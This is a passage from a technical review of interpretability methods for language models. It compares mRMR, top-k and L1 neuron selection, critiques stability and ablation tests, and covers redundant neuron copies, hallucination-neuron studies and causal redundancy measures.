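Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the two methods mostly select different units, but with sets of 61 and 784, the index couldn't exceed 0.08 even if AUC had chosen every L1 unit. In the first four rows, 66 to 86 per cent of the units L1 chose had also passed the AUC test, so L1 was mostly choosing a small part of a large pool of individually good units. In GPT-2, however, the two sets were almost the same size but shared only about 15 units, so most of the units L1 chose were individually weak.

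The paper also states that, for the first four generators, L1 does as well as AUC or better with far fewer units. Its numbers don't establish this. The test it describes averages out all the unselected units and measures how much accuracy the probe loses. But the losses listed for L1, from 0.03 to 1.06 points, are identical to those from another experiment in the paper, which averaged out the selected units and kept the rest. A small loss in that experiment means the probe can do without the selected units, not that they are enough on their own.

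A further experiment kept only the units that L1 selected consistently, and its results imply losses of about 2 to 8 points. New probes trained on those 45 to 62 units did better, reaching 86.5 to 97.2 per cent accuracy, against 90.5 to 98.8 per cent for probes on all 9,216. This is good evidence that a small, jointly selected set can retain most of the signal. It doesn't show that joint selection beats ranking at any given $k$, because there were no equivalent probes on the units with the highest AUC and the set sizes were so different.

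### How many latents a concept needs

The choice between mRMR and top-k ranking matters only if a probe benefits from more than one unit, and with latents this depends on the autoencoder. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ranked latents by each one's F1 score for identifying a concept on its own, then combined the top-ranked latents by requiring all of them to fire. The concepts were ten image classes and the star ratings of sentences from Yelp reviews, and the autoencoders took embeddings of the images and sentences as input.

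With standard autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts scored highest with several latents. For tench, a kind of fish, F1 rose from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 with five, and for one-star reviews it rose from 0.54 to 0.59 with three. A second autoencoder design keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents on each input. Across both designs, 12 of the 15 concepts scored highest with a single latent from the second. For those concepts, changing the autoencoder would help more than changing the selection rule.

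If every latent must fire for the concept to be predicted, adding an exact copy of a latent changes nothing, but adding one that covers a different part of the concept lowers recall, because it doesn't fire on examples that the others catch. This may explain why the F1 curves for very sparse autoencoders usually fell as more latents were added. A linear probe uses a weighted sum, so it could combine such complementary latents, which are the kind mRMR is designed to select. A linear probe might therefore still benefit from added latents even where F1 fell under this rule.

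### Correlated concepts and new text

Because mRMR favors neurons that differ from those already chosen, it may select one that responds to something that merely accompanies the concept in the training data, and tests on one dataset won't reveal this. For example, if French passages in the European Parliament dataset discuss farming more often than the others do, a neuron that responds to farming would carry information about French.

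Suppose activations are Gaussian and two French neurons each average two standard deviations higher on French passages, with a correlation of 0.8 within each class. A farming neuron's average differs by only one standard deviation between the classes, and its noise is independent. After selecting the first French neuron, mRMR gives the second a score of about −0.7 and the farming neuron a slightly positive score, so it picks the farming neuron next. Top-k ranking picks the second French neuron. The farming neuron would not help separate the classes in new text that mentions farming equally often in both, at a rate halfway between the two training averages.

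| Neurons in the probe | Accuracy on similar text | Accuracy on new text |
|---|---|---|
| First French neuron | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Both French neurons (top-k) | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| First French neuron and farming neuron (mRMR) | 86.8% | 81.4% |

The farming neuron is a good choice for text similar to the training data, but on new text mRMR's probe does worse than the first neuron alone. JMI and forward selection would make the same choice, because the farming neuron adds more information about the training labels. The problem is in the dataset, but methods that select for new information are more vulnerable to it than top-k ranking. How often this happens with real neurons is unknown.

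Blicharz and Grunwald ran a test of this general kind, though with L1 only. They selected units and trained a probe on text from four families of generator, then tested the probe on text from a fifth. With 91 to 125 units, accuracy was 76.3 to 93.7 per cent, compared with 88.6 to 99.7 per cent for a probe on all the units. The gap was widest for text from the MPT family, at 13 points. The selected units varied by generator, and the consistent sets for GPT-2 and GPT-4 had no units in common. Repeatedly splitting a dataset of only GPT-2 text would not have revealed this variation.

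### Whether the same units are selected again

Suppose neurons A and B are near-copies, and A's true relevance is 0.02 bits higher. If the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.02 bits, B will have the higher estimate in about one sample in six. mRMR then selects B and puts A later in the order, so the published list of neurons changes even though the probe's predictions barely change. Top-k ranking often avoids this by including both.

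The Jaccard index therefore treats the two methods unequally. If one sample yields A, C and D and another yields B, C and D, the index is 0.5. If eight neurons each had one perfect twin, and chance decided which twin mRMR selected, two lists would share four neurons on average, for an index of about 0.33. A measure that recognises substitutes would match each unit in a set $S$ with its closest counterpart in another set $T$:

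$$\text{match}(S,T)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\max_{j\in T}\,|\rho(a_i,a_j)|$$

If A and B have a correlation of 0.95, the match between the two lists of three is 0.98. A low Jaccard index with a high match means that the lists contain different neurons with similar signals. If both are low, the probe is picking up different signals in different samples.

Antverg and Belinkov's results may be a case of such substitution. They took the 100 highest-ranked units for each attribute in each language. Under difference in means, the lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 units, compared with 13 expected by chance. Lists from the greedy ranking rarely overlapped much between languages. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the low overlap may reflect a weakness of the greedy method. It would also occur if each language had several equivalent units and the greedy search took just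 one of them. The overlap counts are consistent with both explanations, but one could use the match score to distinguish them.

L1 was fairly stable in the BERT study. The Jaccard index between its selections from any two of the 15 training sets averaged 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the generator, while chance would give less than 0.01. The training sets came from repeated five-fold splits of the same texts, so any two shared at least about three quarters of their examples. Selections from entirely separate samples would probably overlap less.

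Stability in that study rose with sample size, from 0.46–0.62 with 2,000 texts to 0.68–0.75 with 7,500. Some of the increase is again due to shared data. The pool held only about 10,000 texts per generator, so two random samples of 7,500 share about 75 per cent of their texts, compared with 20 per cent for samples of 2,000.

The strongest units were the most consistent. For GPT-2 text, the index was 0.93 when the penalty left 14 units, 0.68 with about 100 and 0.49 with about 500. This is encouraging for sparse probes, which use few units, but it may not hold for a layer where the most relevant neurons have close copies.

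*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that autoencoders can do well on functional tests without reproducing the same latents. Retraining an autoencoder can therefore change which latents are available to select, so a list of selected latents may be stable across samples of text but not across training runs.

### A fair test

A useful test would give every selector the same candidate neurons, recorded on the same passages, and use the same type of probe on the neurons selected. It would also use the same relevance score for mRMR and top-k ranking, so that they differ only in the redundancy penalty. Comparing mutual-information mRMR with ranking by difference in means would change the relevance score as well.

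| Comparison | Effect that it isolates |
|---|---|
| mRMR and top-k ranking, same relevance score | The redundancy penalty |
| mRMR and JMI | Ignoring conditional redundancy |
| mRMR and clustering followed by top-k ranking | Penalising copies instead of removing them |
| mRMR and forward selection | Selecting without the probe |
| mRMR and $k$ random picks from the 50 most relevant neurons | Measuring overlap instead of just spreading the picks |

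The last comparison matters because random picks from a pool of good neurons will often avoid copies by luck. If they do as well as mRMR, the thousands of redundancy estimates aren't worth computing. The evaluation also needs a fully random baseline, drawn from the same layers as the selected neurons, to show how easy the concept is to predict.

If a comparison uses a shortlist of neurons, the shortlist should be the same for every selector and long enough not to determine the result. For a small model, a researcher can run the selectors on all the neurons instead and count how many of the selected ones a mean-difference shortlist would have excluded.

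The probe's weight penalty must be tuned separately for each selector on the validation passages, because a strong penalty chosen for top-k ranking would suppress the large opposing weights needed to cancel noise. Repeating the comparison with a second type of classifier would show whether the result depends on the probe.

Selection and fitting should be repeated on many splits of the documents. The splits overlap and so aren't independent trials, which makes it safer to treat concepts as the sample, with the difference between two selectors averaged over the splits for each concept. If that average has a standard deviation of three points across concepts, 100 concepts give a standard error of 0.3 points, small enough to detect an average gain of one point. With ten concepts, the standard error would be almost as large as the gain.

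The test should include some concepts that favour mRMR and some that favour top-k ranking. Two-word phrases have many neurons that can substitute for one another, and "athlete" combines several narrower concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also found that one concept, whether a factual statement is false, has no sparse representation. Probes for it did poorly with few neurons and kept improving up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90 per cent. No selector should do well on this concept with eight neurons, so a high score would suggest a flaw in the dataset.

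Another check is to shuffle the labels among the documents and repeat the entire procedure, including selection. The test AUC should then be about 0.5. A higher value means that information from the test passages has leaked into the selection. For labels on single words, Antverg and Belinkov's control task also measures how much a probe can memorise.

Scores should cover every $k$ from 1 to at least 8, then 16, 32 and 64, because the greedy ranking's advantage in BERT disappeared as the sets of neurons grew. Kantamneni and colleagues use AUC because it doesn't depend on a probe's cut-off, and logistic loss would add information about the probe's confidence. Both methods should also be scored at the same values of $k$ on text from a different source, without reselecting neurons or refitting probes. If mRMR does better than top-k ranking on the original source but worse on the new one, it has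 probably been selecting neurons that track correlated concepts.

Recording the average correlation among the neurons in each set will also make the results easier to explain. If mRMR lowers this correlation without improving prediction, redundancy was doing little harm to the top-k probe. To check that mRMR works as intended, the researcher can add ten noisy copies of the most relevant neuron to the data and run every selector again. Top-k ranking should fill an eight-neuron probe mostly with copies, and mRMR should select other neurons first. If mRMR doesn't, the fault is in the estimates or the scaling, and a null result on the real neurons would be only weak evidence against the method.

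## Testing whether the model uses the selected neurons

A probe can accurately predict whether text is French from neurons that have no effect on the model's output. Testing whether the model uses these neurons requires changing their activations while it runs and seeing how its output changes. With mRMR, this test can easily make the selected neurons look unimportant, because the redundant neurons left out of the probe are still active and can have the same effect on the output.

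### The basic test

The researcher changes the selected neurons on held-out text and measures how much the model's loss rises, both on passages with the concept and on passages without it. For a selected set $S$ and the concept of French, the selective effect is

$$E(S)=\Delta_{\text{French}}(S)-\Delta_{\text{other}}(S)$$

where each $\Delta$ is a rise in loss. The researcher then computes the same quantity for many random sets of equal size. If $m$ of $N$ random sets have an effect at least as large as $E(S)$, the p-value is $(m+1)/(N+1)$. With 19 random sets it can't fall below 0.05, and with 99 it can reach 0.01.

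Subtracting the effect on other text matters because silencing neurons that the model needs for all text would also raise its loss on French. The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues silenced in their 70-million-parameter model passes this check because the model's loss on other text hardly changed. They found the same for neurons that respond to Go code and to US patent documents.

The random sets should come from the same layers as the selected neurons and be about as active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes such a test on tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt. Silencing nine selected latents together cut accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while silencing random sets of equally active latents left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Without matching, a few unusual sets can dominate the comparison. In *Finding and using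 interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), some random sets happened to contain very active latents, and these sets did so much damage that the average damage across random sets was far above the median.

The test also has to measure the model's own output. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected units' activations for a human-written text with those from a machine-written one. This changed the probe's classification to "machine" in 1.1 to 8.2 per cent of cases, depending on the text generator, which was 10 to 16 times as often as with random sets of units. But the probe reads the selected units directly, so the experiment shows that they affect the probe and doesn't show whether BERT's later layers use them.

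### Ways to change an activation

Suppose a neuron averages 5 on French text and 2 on everything else, and one passage in nine is French. The common interventions would change its average activation as follows.

| Intervention | On French text | On other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, averaging over all text | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Mean ablation, averaging over non-French text | 2 | 2 |
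| Shift towards the non-French average | 2 | unchanged |
| The same shift, eight times as large | −19 | unchanged |

Zero ablation removes the neuron's resting level of 2 as well as its French signal. If later layers rely on that resting level, the model will get worse in general, and the neuron will look important for reasons unrelated to French. This is less of a problem for sparse-autoencoder latents, which are usually zero.

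Mean ablation leaves a neuron at a resting level, but that level depends on the mix of text used to compute the average. In a dataset that is half French, the average would be 3.5. French passages would keep half of the French signal and other passages would gain the same amount, so the test would understate the effect on French and disturb the other text. Averaging over non-French text avoids both errors, as in the study that silenced 780 French neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

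A shift adds the difference between the two class averages to the neuron's activation, which still varies from passage to passage. This tests whether the output follows the neuron, but a large enough shift can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Shifting in only one direction can also miss an effect. In a toy model tested in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the matched unit pointed the opposite way from the concept. Increasing its activation drove the output below zero, where the model clips it, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Testing shifts in both directions would expose this kind of error.

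Scaling and patching are also common. Scaling multiplies an activation by a chosen factor, so it has no effect when the activation is zero. Patching, which Blicharz and Grunwald used, replaces activations with those from another real text. Each patched value occurs naturally, but patching neuron A without its copies produces a mixture of French and non-French signals that would rarely, if ever, occur otherwise.

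### A comparison of rankings in multilingual BERT

The most relevant intervention experiment is in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021). Antverg and Belinkov tested which of the three rankings they had compared for probing put units that multilingual BERT uses at the top. They changed the top-ranked units in one layer for every word with a given attribute, such as tense, then ran the remaining layers and looked at which word the model predicted.

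They counted a change as successful if the model kept the right dictionary word but gave it the wrong value of the attribute. If the attribute is tense, turning "makes" into "made" is a success, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" is not. For unit $i$, the shift from value $z$ to value $z'$ was

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i+\alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z')-q_i(z)\big)$$

where $q_i(z)$ is the unit's average on words with value $z$. The multiplier $\alpha_i$ fell from 8 for the top-ranked unit to 0 for the lowest. Each entry below gives the share of predictions that changed in the right way, and the number of units shifted, at the point where shifting more units stopped helping.

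| Attribute and layer | Difference in means | Weights of a linear probe | Greedy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 40%, 80 units | 23%, 150 units | 16%, 140 units |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 37%, 50 units | 29%, 50 units | 25%, 80 units |
| English tense, layer 7 | 34%, 30 units | 37%, 50 units | 34%, 70 units |

Difference in means beat the greedy ranking in 23 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and tied in the other. It needed fewer units in 20 of the 24. This reverses the result for small probes, where the greedy ranking was best. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, difference in means beat the greedy ranking every time, but its lead over the probe's weights was much less clear than in the first model, with 11 wins, 8 losses and 5 ties.

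Ablation had much less effect. Shifting the top 50 units for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 37 per cent of predictions in the intended way and another 12 per cent in other ways. Setting the same units to zero changed none in the intended way and gave an error rate of 1 per cent. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 without affecting the output. This may be partly because they didn't mask the words. BERT only had to reproduce a word that was already in its input, and many units probably encode that word's identity.

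Of the three rankings, the greedy one is most like mRMR, because it gains little from adding a unit that duplicates those already selected. Difference in means tends to include the duplicates, and shifting them all together should have a larger effect. That could explain why difference in means does well, but so could the design of the test. The test shifts each unit in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and this ranking picks the units with the largest differences, so it changes the vector the most for a given number of units. A fairer test would scale the shifts so that every ranking changed the vector by the same amount.

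Antverg and Belinkov attribute the greedy ranking's poor result to its classifier, which did well at probing partly by memorising words. mRMR doesn't use that classifier, and nobody has tested mRMR this way. But the experiment shows that a ranking can be the best for small probes and the worst for changing a model's output, so good probe accuracy would not prove that mRMR finds neurons the model uses.

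### How discarded copies hide an effect

The earlier example with three copies shows how mRMR can make it seem that the model doesn't use a concept when it does. Neurons A, B and C are the copies, D is distinct, and mRMR selects A and D with a budget of two. Suppose the model does not use D, and either adds the copies' signals, needs only one copy to be active, or uses only B. The table shows the effect of each intervention as a share of the full French signal.

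| Intervention | Adds the copies | Needs any one copy | Reads only B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence A and D (mRMR's picks) | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Silence A and B | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Silence A, B and C | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch A on in English text | 33% | 100% | 0% |

The model uses the copies in all three cases, but ablating the neurons mRMR picks has no effect in two of them and produces only a third of the full effect in the other. With a budget of three, top-k ranking would select A, B and C, and ablating those would produce the full effect. An ablation test can therefore favour top-k ranking simply because that method selects all the copies.

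Activating a neuron can reveal a role that silencing it misses. If any one copy is enough, activating A in English text produces the full French signal, even though silencing A in French text does nothing. Blicharz and Grunwald found a similar asymmetry, with patching affecting their probe much more than mean ablation did. But activating A produces no signal if the model uses only B, so it can't replace a test of the whole group.

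*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words in a language model with an unusual type of MLP. Ablating the unit's output raised the loss by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output, which removed every unit's contribution to it, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. The paper concludes that the unit was redundant rather than irrelevant.

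This problem can affect any sparse probe, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It may be why silencing one French neuron in their 6.9-billion-parameter model raised loss on French by only 0.2 per cent. mRMR makes the problem worse because it is designed to exclude neurons that duplicate those already selected.

### Testing the whole group

To fix this, the researcher can find the copies again and change them together with the selected neurons. One way to find them is to list, for each selected neuron, every other neuron whose absolute correlation with it exceeds a cut-off such as 0.7. This takes little extra work, because mRMR has already measured the other neurons' redundancy with every pick except the last. The researcher only has to save those values and make one more pass for the last pick. Eight picks in Llama 3.1 8B give about 3.7 million values in total.

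The other way is to select a set, remove it from the pool and select again, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest. The researcher stops when a new probe does no better than one trained on shuffled labels. This finds neurons that predict French but don't closely resemble any earlier pick, including groups that are informative only in combination. It also picks up neurons that respond to something correlated with French, such as farming. If the concept is spread across very many neurons, the search may not stop until it has selected most of the layer. Removing a direction from the layer's output then makes more sense than listing neurons.

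Once the researcher has the selected neurons $P$ and their neighbours $N$, three interventions reveal more than one. They silence $P$ alone, $N$ alone and both together, then compute

$$\Delta(P\cup N)-\Delta(P)-\Delta(N)$$

In the example, $P$ contains A, and $N$ contains B and C. The result is zero if the model adds the copies or reads only B, and 100 per cent of the French signal if any one copy is enough. A clearly positive value means that each group can compensate for the loss of the other. The same test could explain the small effect in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If silencing the French neuron together with its neighbours raised the loss on French far more than silencing equally large control groups, copies would be the likely reason. If the loss still barely changed, the neuron and its neighbours probably contribute little.

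Copies also need a stricter control than random neurons, namely a group of equally correlated neurons that have nothing to do with French. Suppose 40 neurons all push a layer's output in the same direction. Their sum varies 40 times as much as one neuron if they are perfect copies, but only about 6.3 times as much if they vary independently, because much of the variation cancels. Mean-ablating 40 copies can therefore disturb the model about six times as much as mean-ablating 40 unrelated neurons, whatever the copies respond to.

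A null result for a whole group of neurons is much stronger evidence than a null result for a few selected ones. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, removing families of up to 194 related latents still had no selective effect on the model's estimate of direction, so the earlier null result wasn't due to testing only one latent. A null result for a group could still be wrong if the group is incomplete or if other parts of the model compensate. A positive result for a group doesn't show which members the model needs.

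### Conflicting results on hallucination neurons

The recent dispute over "hallucination neurons" shows how much these choices matter. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict when a language model will make up an answer. They asked the model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the size of its contribution relative to its layer's total output. They then fitted an L1 probe and kept the neurons with positive weights, at most 0.035 per cent of the neurons in each of six models.

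These neurons predicted wrong answers better than random sets of equal size in almost every test. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, prediction accuracy on trivia was 76.9 per cent, against 62.0 per cent for random neurons. Gao's team then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, trust misleading passages, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions, though some curves dipped along the way. The published curves cover only the selected neurons, so they don't show how much of the change would also have come from scaling random neurons.

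In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection with stricter labels on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. Detection worked again, but L1 had left out neurons strongly correlated with those it selected, as mRMR would. Of the 22 neurons selected from Gemma across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Resampling the training data also changed the selection considerably, with an average Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.69.

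Silencing the selected neurons had little effect. Accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent on trivia in Gemma, and from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent on medical questions in the medical model. Cavus and colleagues regard this as a causal effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the silenced model with the unchanged one. Silencing random neurons from the same layers gave an accuracy of 48.2 per cent in Gemma, a drop over half as large as the one from the selected neurons. In the medical model, it raised accuracy to 50.4 per cent, a change twice as large as the fall from the selected neurons. It is also odd that silencing "hallucination neurons" made answers less accurate. The team proposed comparing the selected neurons with their correlated neighbours, which would have tested the role of copies directly, but did not do so.

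In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions. A probe on one layer detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86. Neurons chosen by their individual AUC beat random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two did equally well by about 300. For the intervention, the team shifted the neurons with the largest contributions to the layer's output. This changed the output by 0.012 on their measure, against 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for the targeted shifts, and stronger shifts didn't help.

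| Study | Intervention | Effect of selected neurons | Effect of random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Scaling by 0 to 3 | Compliance generally rose with the factor | Not shown in the curves |
| Cavus and colleagues | Silencing | Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 0.9 points | Fell by 1.4 points and rose by 1.8 |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Shifting | 0.012 | 0.008 |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gao's team measured compliance and the other two measured whether answers were correct. A neuron could make a model more likely to comply without determining whether its answer is correct. Untouched copies may also have weakened the effects that Cavus and colleagues measured. Copies are a less convincing explanation for the medical study, because Vankadaru's team also shifted activations along the average difference between wrong and right answers, which should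 move any copies in the same layer, and still got no reliable control. Copies in other layers could still have preserved the behaviour.

The medical study's null result is weaker on some datasets than on others. On one dataset, Llama gave only 89 wrong answers, so the fifth of the data held out for testing has about 18. The datasets with more wrong answers provide better evidence, and targeted shifts had no advantage on those either.

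### Silencing clusters of neurons

Cluster-based ablation changes a group of related neurons at once, so in principle it should avoid the problem of discarded copies. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, compared it with ablating individually chosen neurons in GPT-2 large, another old model. The task was to predict a person's gender from a short biography. They chose individual neurons by how much removing each one changed the probability of gendered words such as "king" and "mother".

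| Neurons silenced | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 "male" neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 "male" neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 11 "female" neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |
| Top cluster of 2 | 87.9% | 52.3% |
| Top cluster of 100 | 16.8% | 9.7% |

Measuring accuracy separately for men and women exaggerates how selective the effect of the individually chosen neurons is. The model has to choose between two genders, so making male words less likely raises accuracy for women. With 11 "male" neurons silenced, it predicts "female" for nearly everyone. It may no longer represent gender, or it may still represent gender but be less likely to produce male words. An AUC computed from the probabilities of the two genders would help distinguish these cases.

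Silencing the top cluster lowered accuracy for both genders, which Kavuri and colleagues interpret as disrupting the model's ability to link people to pronouns. The figures are hard to interpret because, under the scoring rule they describe, the two accuracies of a model that ignored gender would add up to 100 per cent. Those in the last row add up to only 26.5 per cent, which would mean that the model usually got gender backwards. They also don't report results for silencing random groups of neurons of the same size.

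The clusters also weren't groups of copies, because Kavuri's team grouped neurons by their activation on a single input, a vector representing the concept. Neurons that match on one input can behave quite differently on others, so silencing such a cluster may remove many unrelated neurons. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) reports a cleaner result for a transformer trained on recordings of brain activity. The clusters in that study contained latents that responded selectively to the same orientation of a striped pattern. Silencing one cluster made that orientation much harder to decode and had little effect on other orientations. A test of mRMR's discarded copies should likewise group neurons that respond alike across many inputs.

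### Retraining after removal

Even if silencing a group of neurons removes a concept, the model may recover it with further training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small models to label names in text, such as those of people and places. They ranked the neurons by difference in means for location names and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, the F1 score for all types of name fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915.

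The drop in F1 after removing the top-ranked half doesn't show that the ranking found the right neurons, because removing half of a model does a lot of damage anyway. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half cut F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than removing the top-ranked half caused. The model recovered more slowly after random removal but eventually regained its original score.

Lo and colleagues found that the neurons that took over a removed concept had often responded to similar concepts before the removal. The near-copies that mRMR discards are natural candidates to take over a concept, but nobody has tested this. Retraining changes the model's weights, so a neuron that takes over a concept may have played no part in it before the removal. Someone who wants to remove a concept permanently should therefore retrain the edited model briefly, select neurons again from the whole pool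 and repeat the intervention.

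## Where similar activations and shared causal roles come apart

The methods so far treat two neurons as copies when their activations are similar. But activations only show what a neuron responds to, and its effect on the model also depends on its output weights and on the later components that use its output.

An MLP neuron adds the vector $a_iw_i$ to the token's vector, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_i$ is its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. At the end of the model, each possible next token has a direction $u$, and its score (or logit) depends on how far the final vector points in that direction. Leaving out normalisation and any later components, the neuron changes the token's score by

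$$a_i\,(w_i\cdot u)$$

mRMR compares neurons using $a_i$ alone, so it can mistake neurons with opposite effects for copies, and neurons that can replace each other for distinct ones.

### Identical activations with opposite effects

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on French passages and 0 on everything else. One raises the score of a certain French word by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, so together they leave it unchanged. Once mRMR has selected one of these neurons, it treats the other as redundant, and the activations don't determine which one it selects first.

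If mRMR keeps the plus neuron, silencing it lowers the word's score by 2, which suggests that the model relies on it to produce French. If mRMR keeps the minus neuron, silencing it raises the score by 2, which suggests that it suppresses French. Each result is correct for that neuron, but neither shows that the two effects cancel. Silencing the selected neuron together with its copies, the remedy for discarded copies, would show no effect. The pair may still affect the scores of other words, because neurons that cancel on one word can reinforce each other on another.

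### Different activations with interchangeable effects

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives an example of the opposite mismatch, in which two neurons respond to different things but can have almost the same effect on a narrow set of questions. One neuron detects geography terms, the other detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names.

Suppose, for example, that half the questions in a dataset have a country as the answer. The geography neuron fires on 90 per cent of those questions and on 50 per cent of the rest. The politics neuron fires at the same rates, independently of the geography neuron within each class. Their correlation is only 0.19. Each neuron has a relevance of 0.147 bits, and their mutual information is 0.025 bits. After selecting one, mRMR therefore gives the other a score of 0.122 and is likely to keep both.

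That choice makes sense for prediction, because two partly independent clues are better than one. But suppose a later step raises the score of country names by 2 whenever at least one of the neurons fires. Both fire on 81 per cent of the questions with a country answer, and on those questions either neuron alone would be enough to raise the score. Averaged over all questions with a country answer, silencing one neuron lowers the score by 0.18, while silencing both lowers it by 1.98.

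### Causal redundancy by paired ablation

Paired ablation applies the earlier test of selected neurons and their neighbours to just two neurons. If $\Delta$ is the fall in the answer's score, their causal redundancy is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

$$C(i,j)=\Delta(i,j)-\Delta(i)-\Delta(j)$$

The table gives the values for a passage on which both neurons fire.

| How the neurons affect the answer | Silence one | Silence the other | Silence both | $C$ |
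|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus and minus neurons | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies whose effects add | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The step needs both neurons | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

As before, a positive $C$ means that each neuron compensates for the loss of the other. The geography and politics neurons have an average $C$ of 1.62 on questions with a country answer. A negative $C$ means that the neurons depend on each other, so losing one causes most of the damage that losing both would cause. The plus and minus neurons have a $C$ of zero because each has the same effect whether or not the other is active.

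Two copies whose effects add also score zero, even though a model could do without one if the other became twice as strong. A score of zero therefore doesn't rule out duplication.

The result also depends on how the researcher measures damage. Suppose two copies each add 2 to the answer's score lead over a single alternative, and nothing else affects that lead. Measured in scores, their effects add and $C$ is zero. But the answer's probability falls from 98 to 88 per cent without one copy and to 50 per cent without both, so $C$ measured in probabilities is 0.28. Measured by the model's loss, $C$ is 0.46 nats. Scores are therefore safer than probabilities or loss for this test.

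### Why single ablations miss redundant causes

An ordinary ablation tests whether an effect disappears when one component is removed. Mueller traces this approach to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an effect depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. Overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the effect, is a problem for this definition. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would shatter it, removing only one throw would not save the bottle, so testing the throws one at a time would find no cause.

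In a related case, preemption, one cause prevents another from acting. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Similarly, a language model may have a backup component that has no effect until a researcher silences the main one. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the main component and miss the backup. If the backup compensated perfectly, ablation would miss both, because silencing the main component wouldn't change the output.

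Mueller argues that this is a bigger problem in neural networks than in everyday life, because all the neurons in a layer act at once. It could also bias the results if models encode some kinds of concepts more redundantly than others, because single ablations would miss those kinds more often.

His remedies include ablating sets of components, using more varied text, and activating components where they are normally off. With more varied questions, the geography neuron would more often fire without the politics neuron, and silencing the geography neuron in those cases would have a visible effect.

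Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He notes that components with the same effect often add their contributions, in which case each has a measurable effect of its own.

### Can similar components replace one another?

The most direct evidence concerns attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, silenced one head, multiplied the output of another head in the same layer by whatever factor helped most, and measured the share of the damage that this undid:

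$$S_{i\to j}=1-\frac{\text{damage without } i \text{, with } j \text{ rescaled}}{\text{damage without } i}$$

They tested this in an image model, using 12 images, 12 layers and six heads per layer, with five candidate substitutes for each head. They ranked the candidates by several measures that take less compute than $S$ and compared each ranking with the one from $S$. The table gives the average rank correlation over 861 rankings.

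| Cheaper measure | Correlation with substitutability |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the heads' outputs | 0.009 |
| Similarity of their attention patterns | 0.018 |
| Cosine similarity of their weights | −0.005 |
| Taylor importance of the candidate | 0.24 |

Taylor importance is a gradient-based estimate of how much the output would change if a head were removed. It predicted substitutability better than any of the similarity measures, even though it doesn't compare heads.

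The best substitute also changed from image to image. For the median head, the most common best substitute was best on only 31 per cent of 32 images, close to the roughly 29 per cent expected from choosing among five candidates at random. This variation wasn't just noise, because the best substitute for an image stayed the same 83 per cent of the time after mild colour changes. A single redundancy value for each pair of heads would therefore miss most of the variation.

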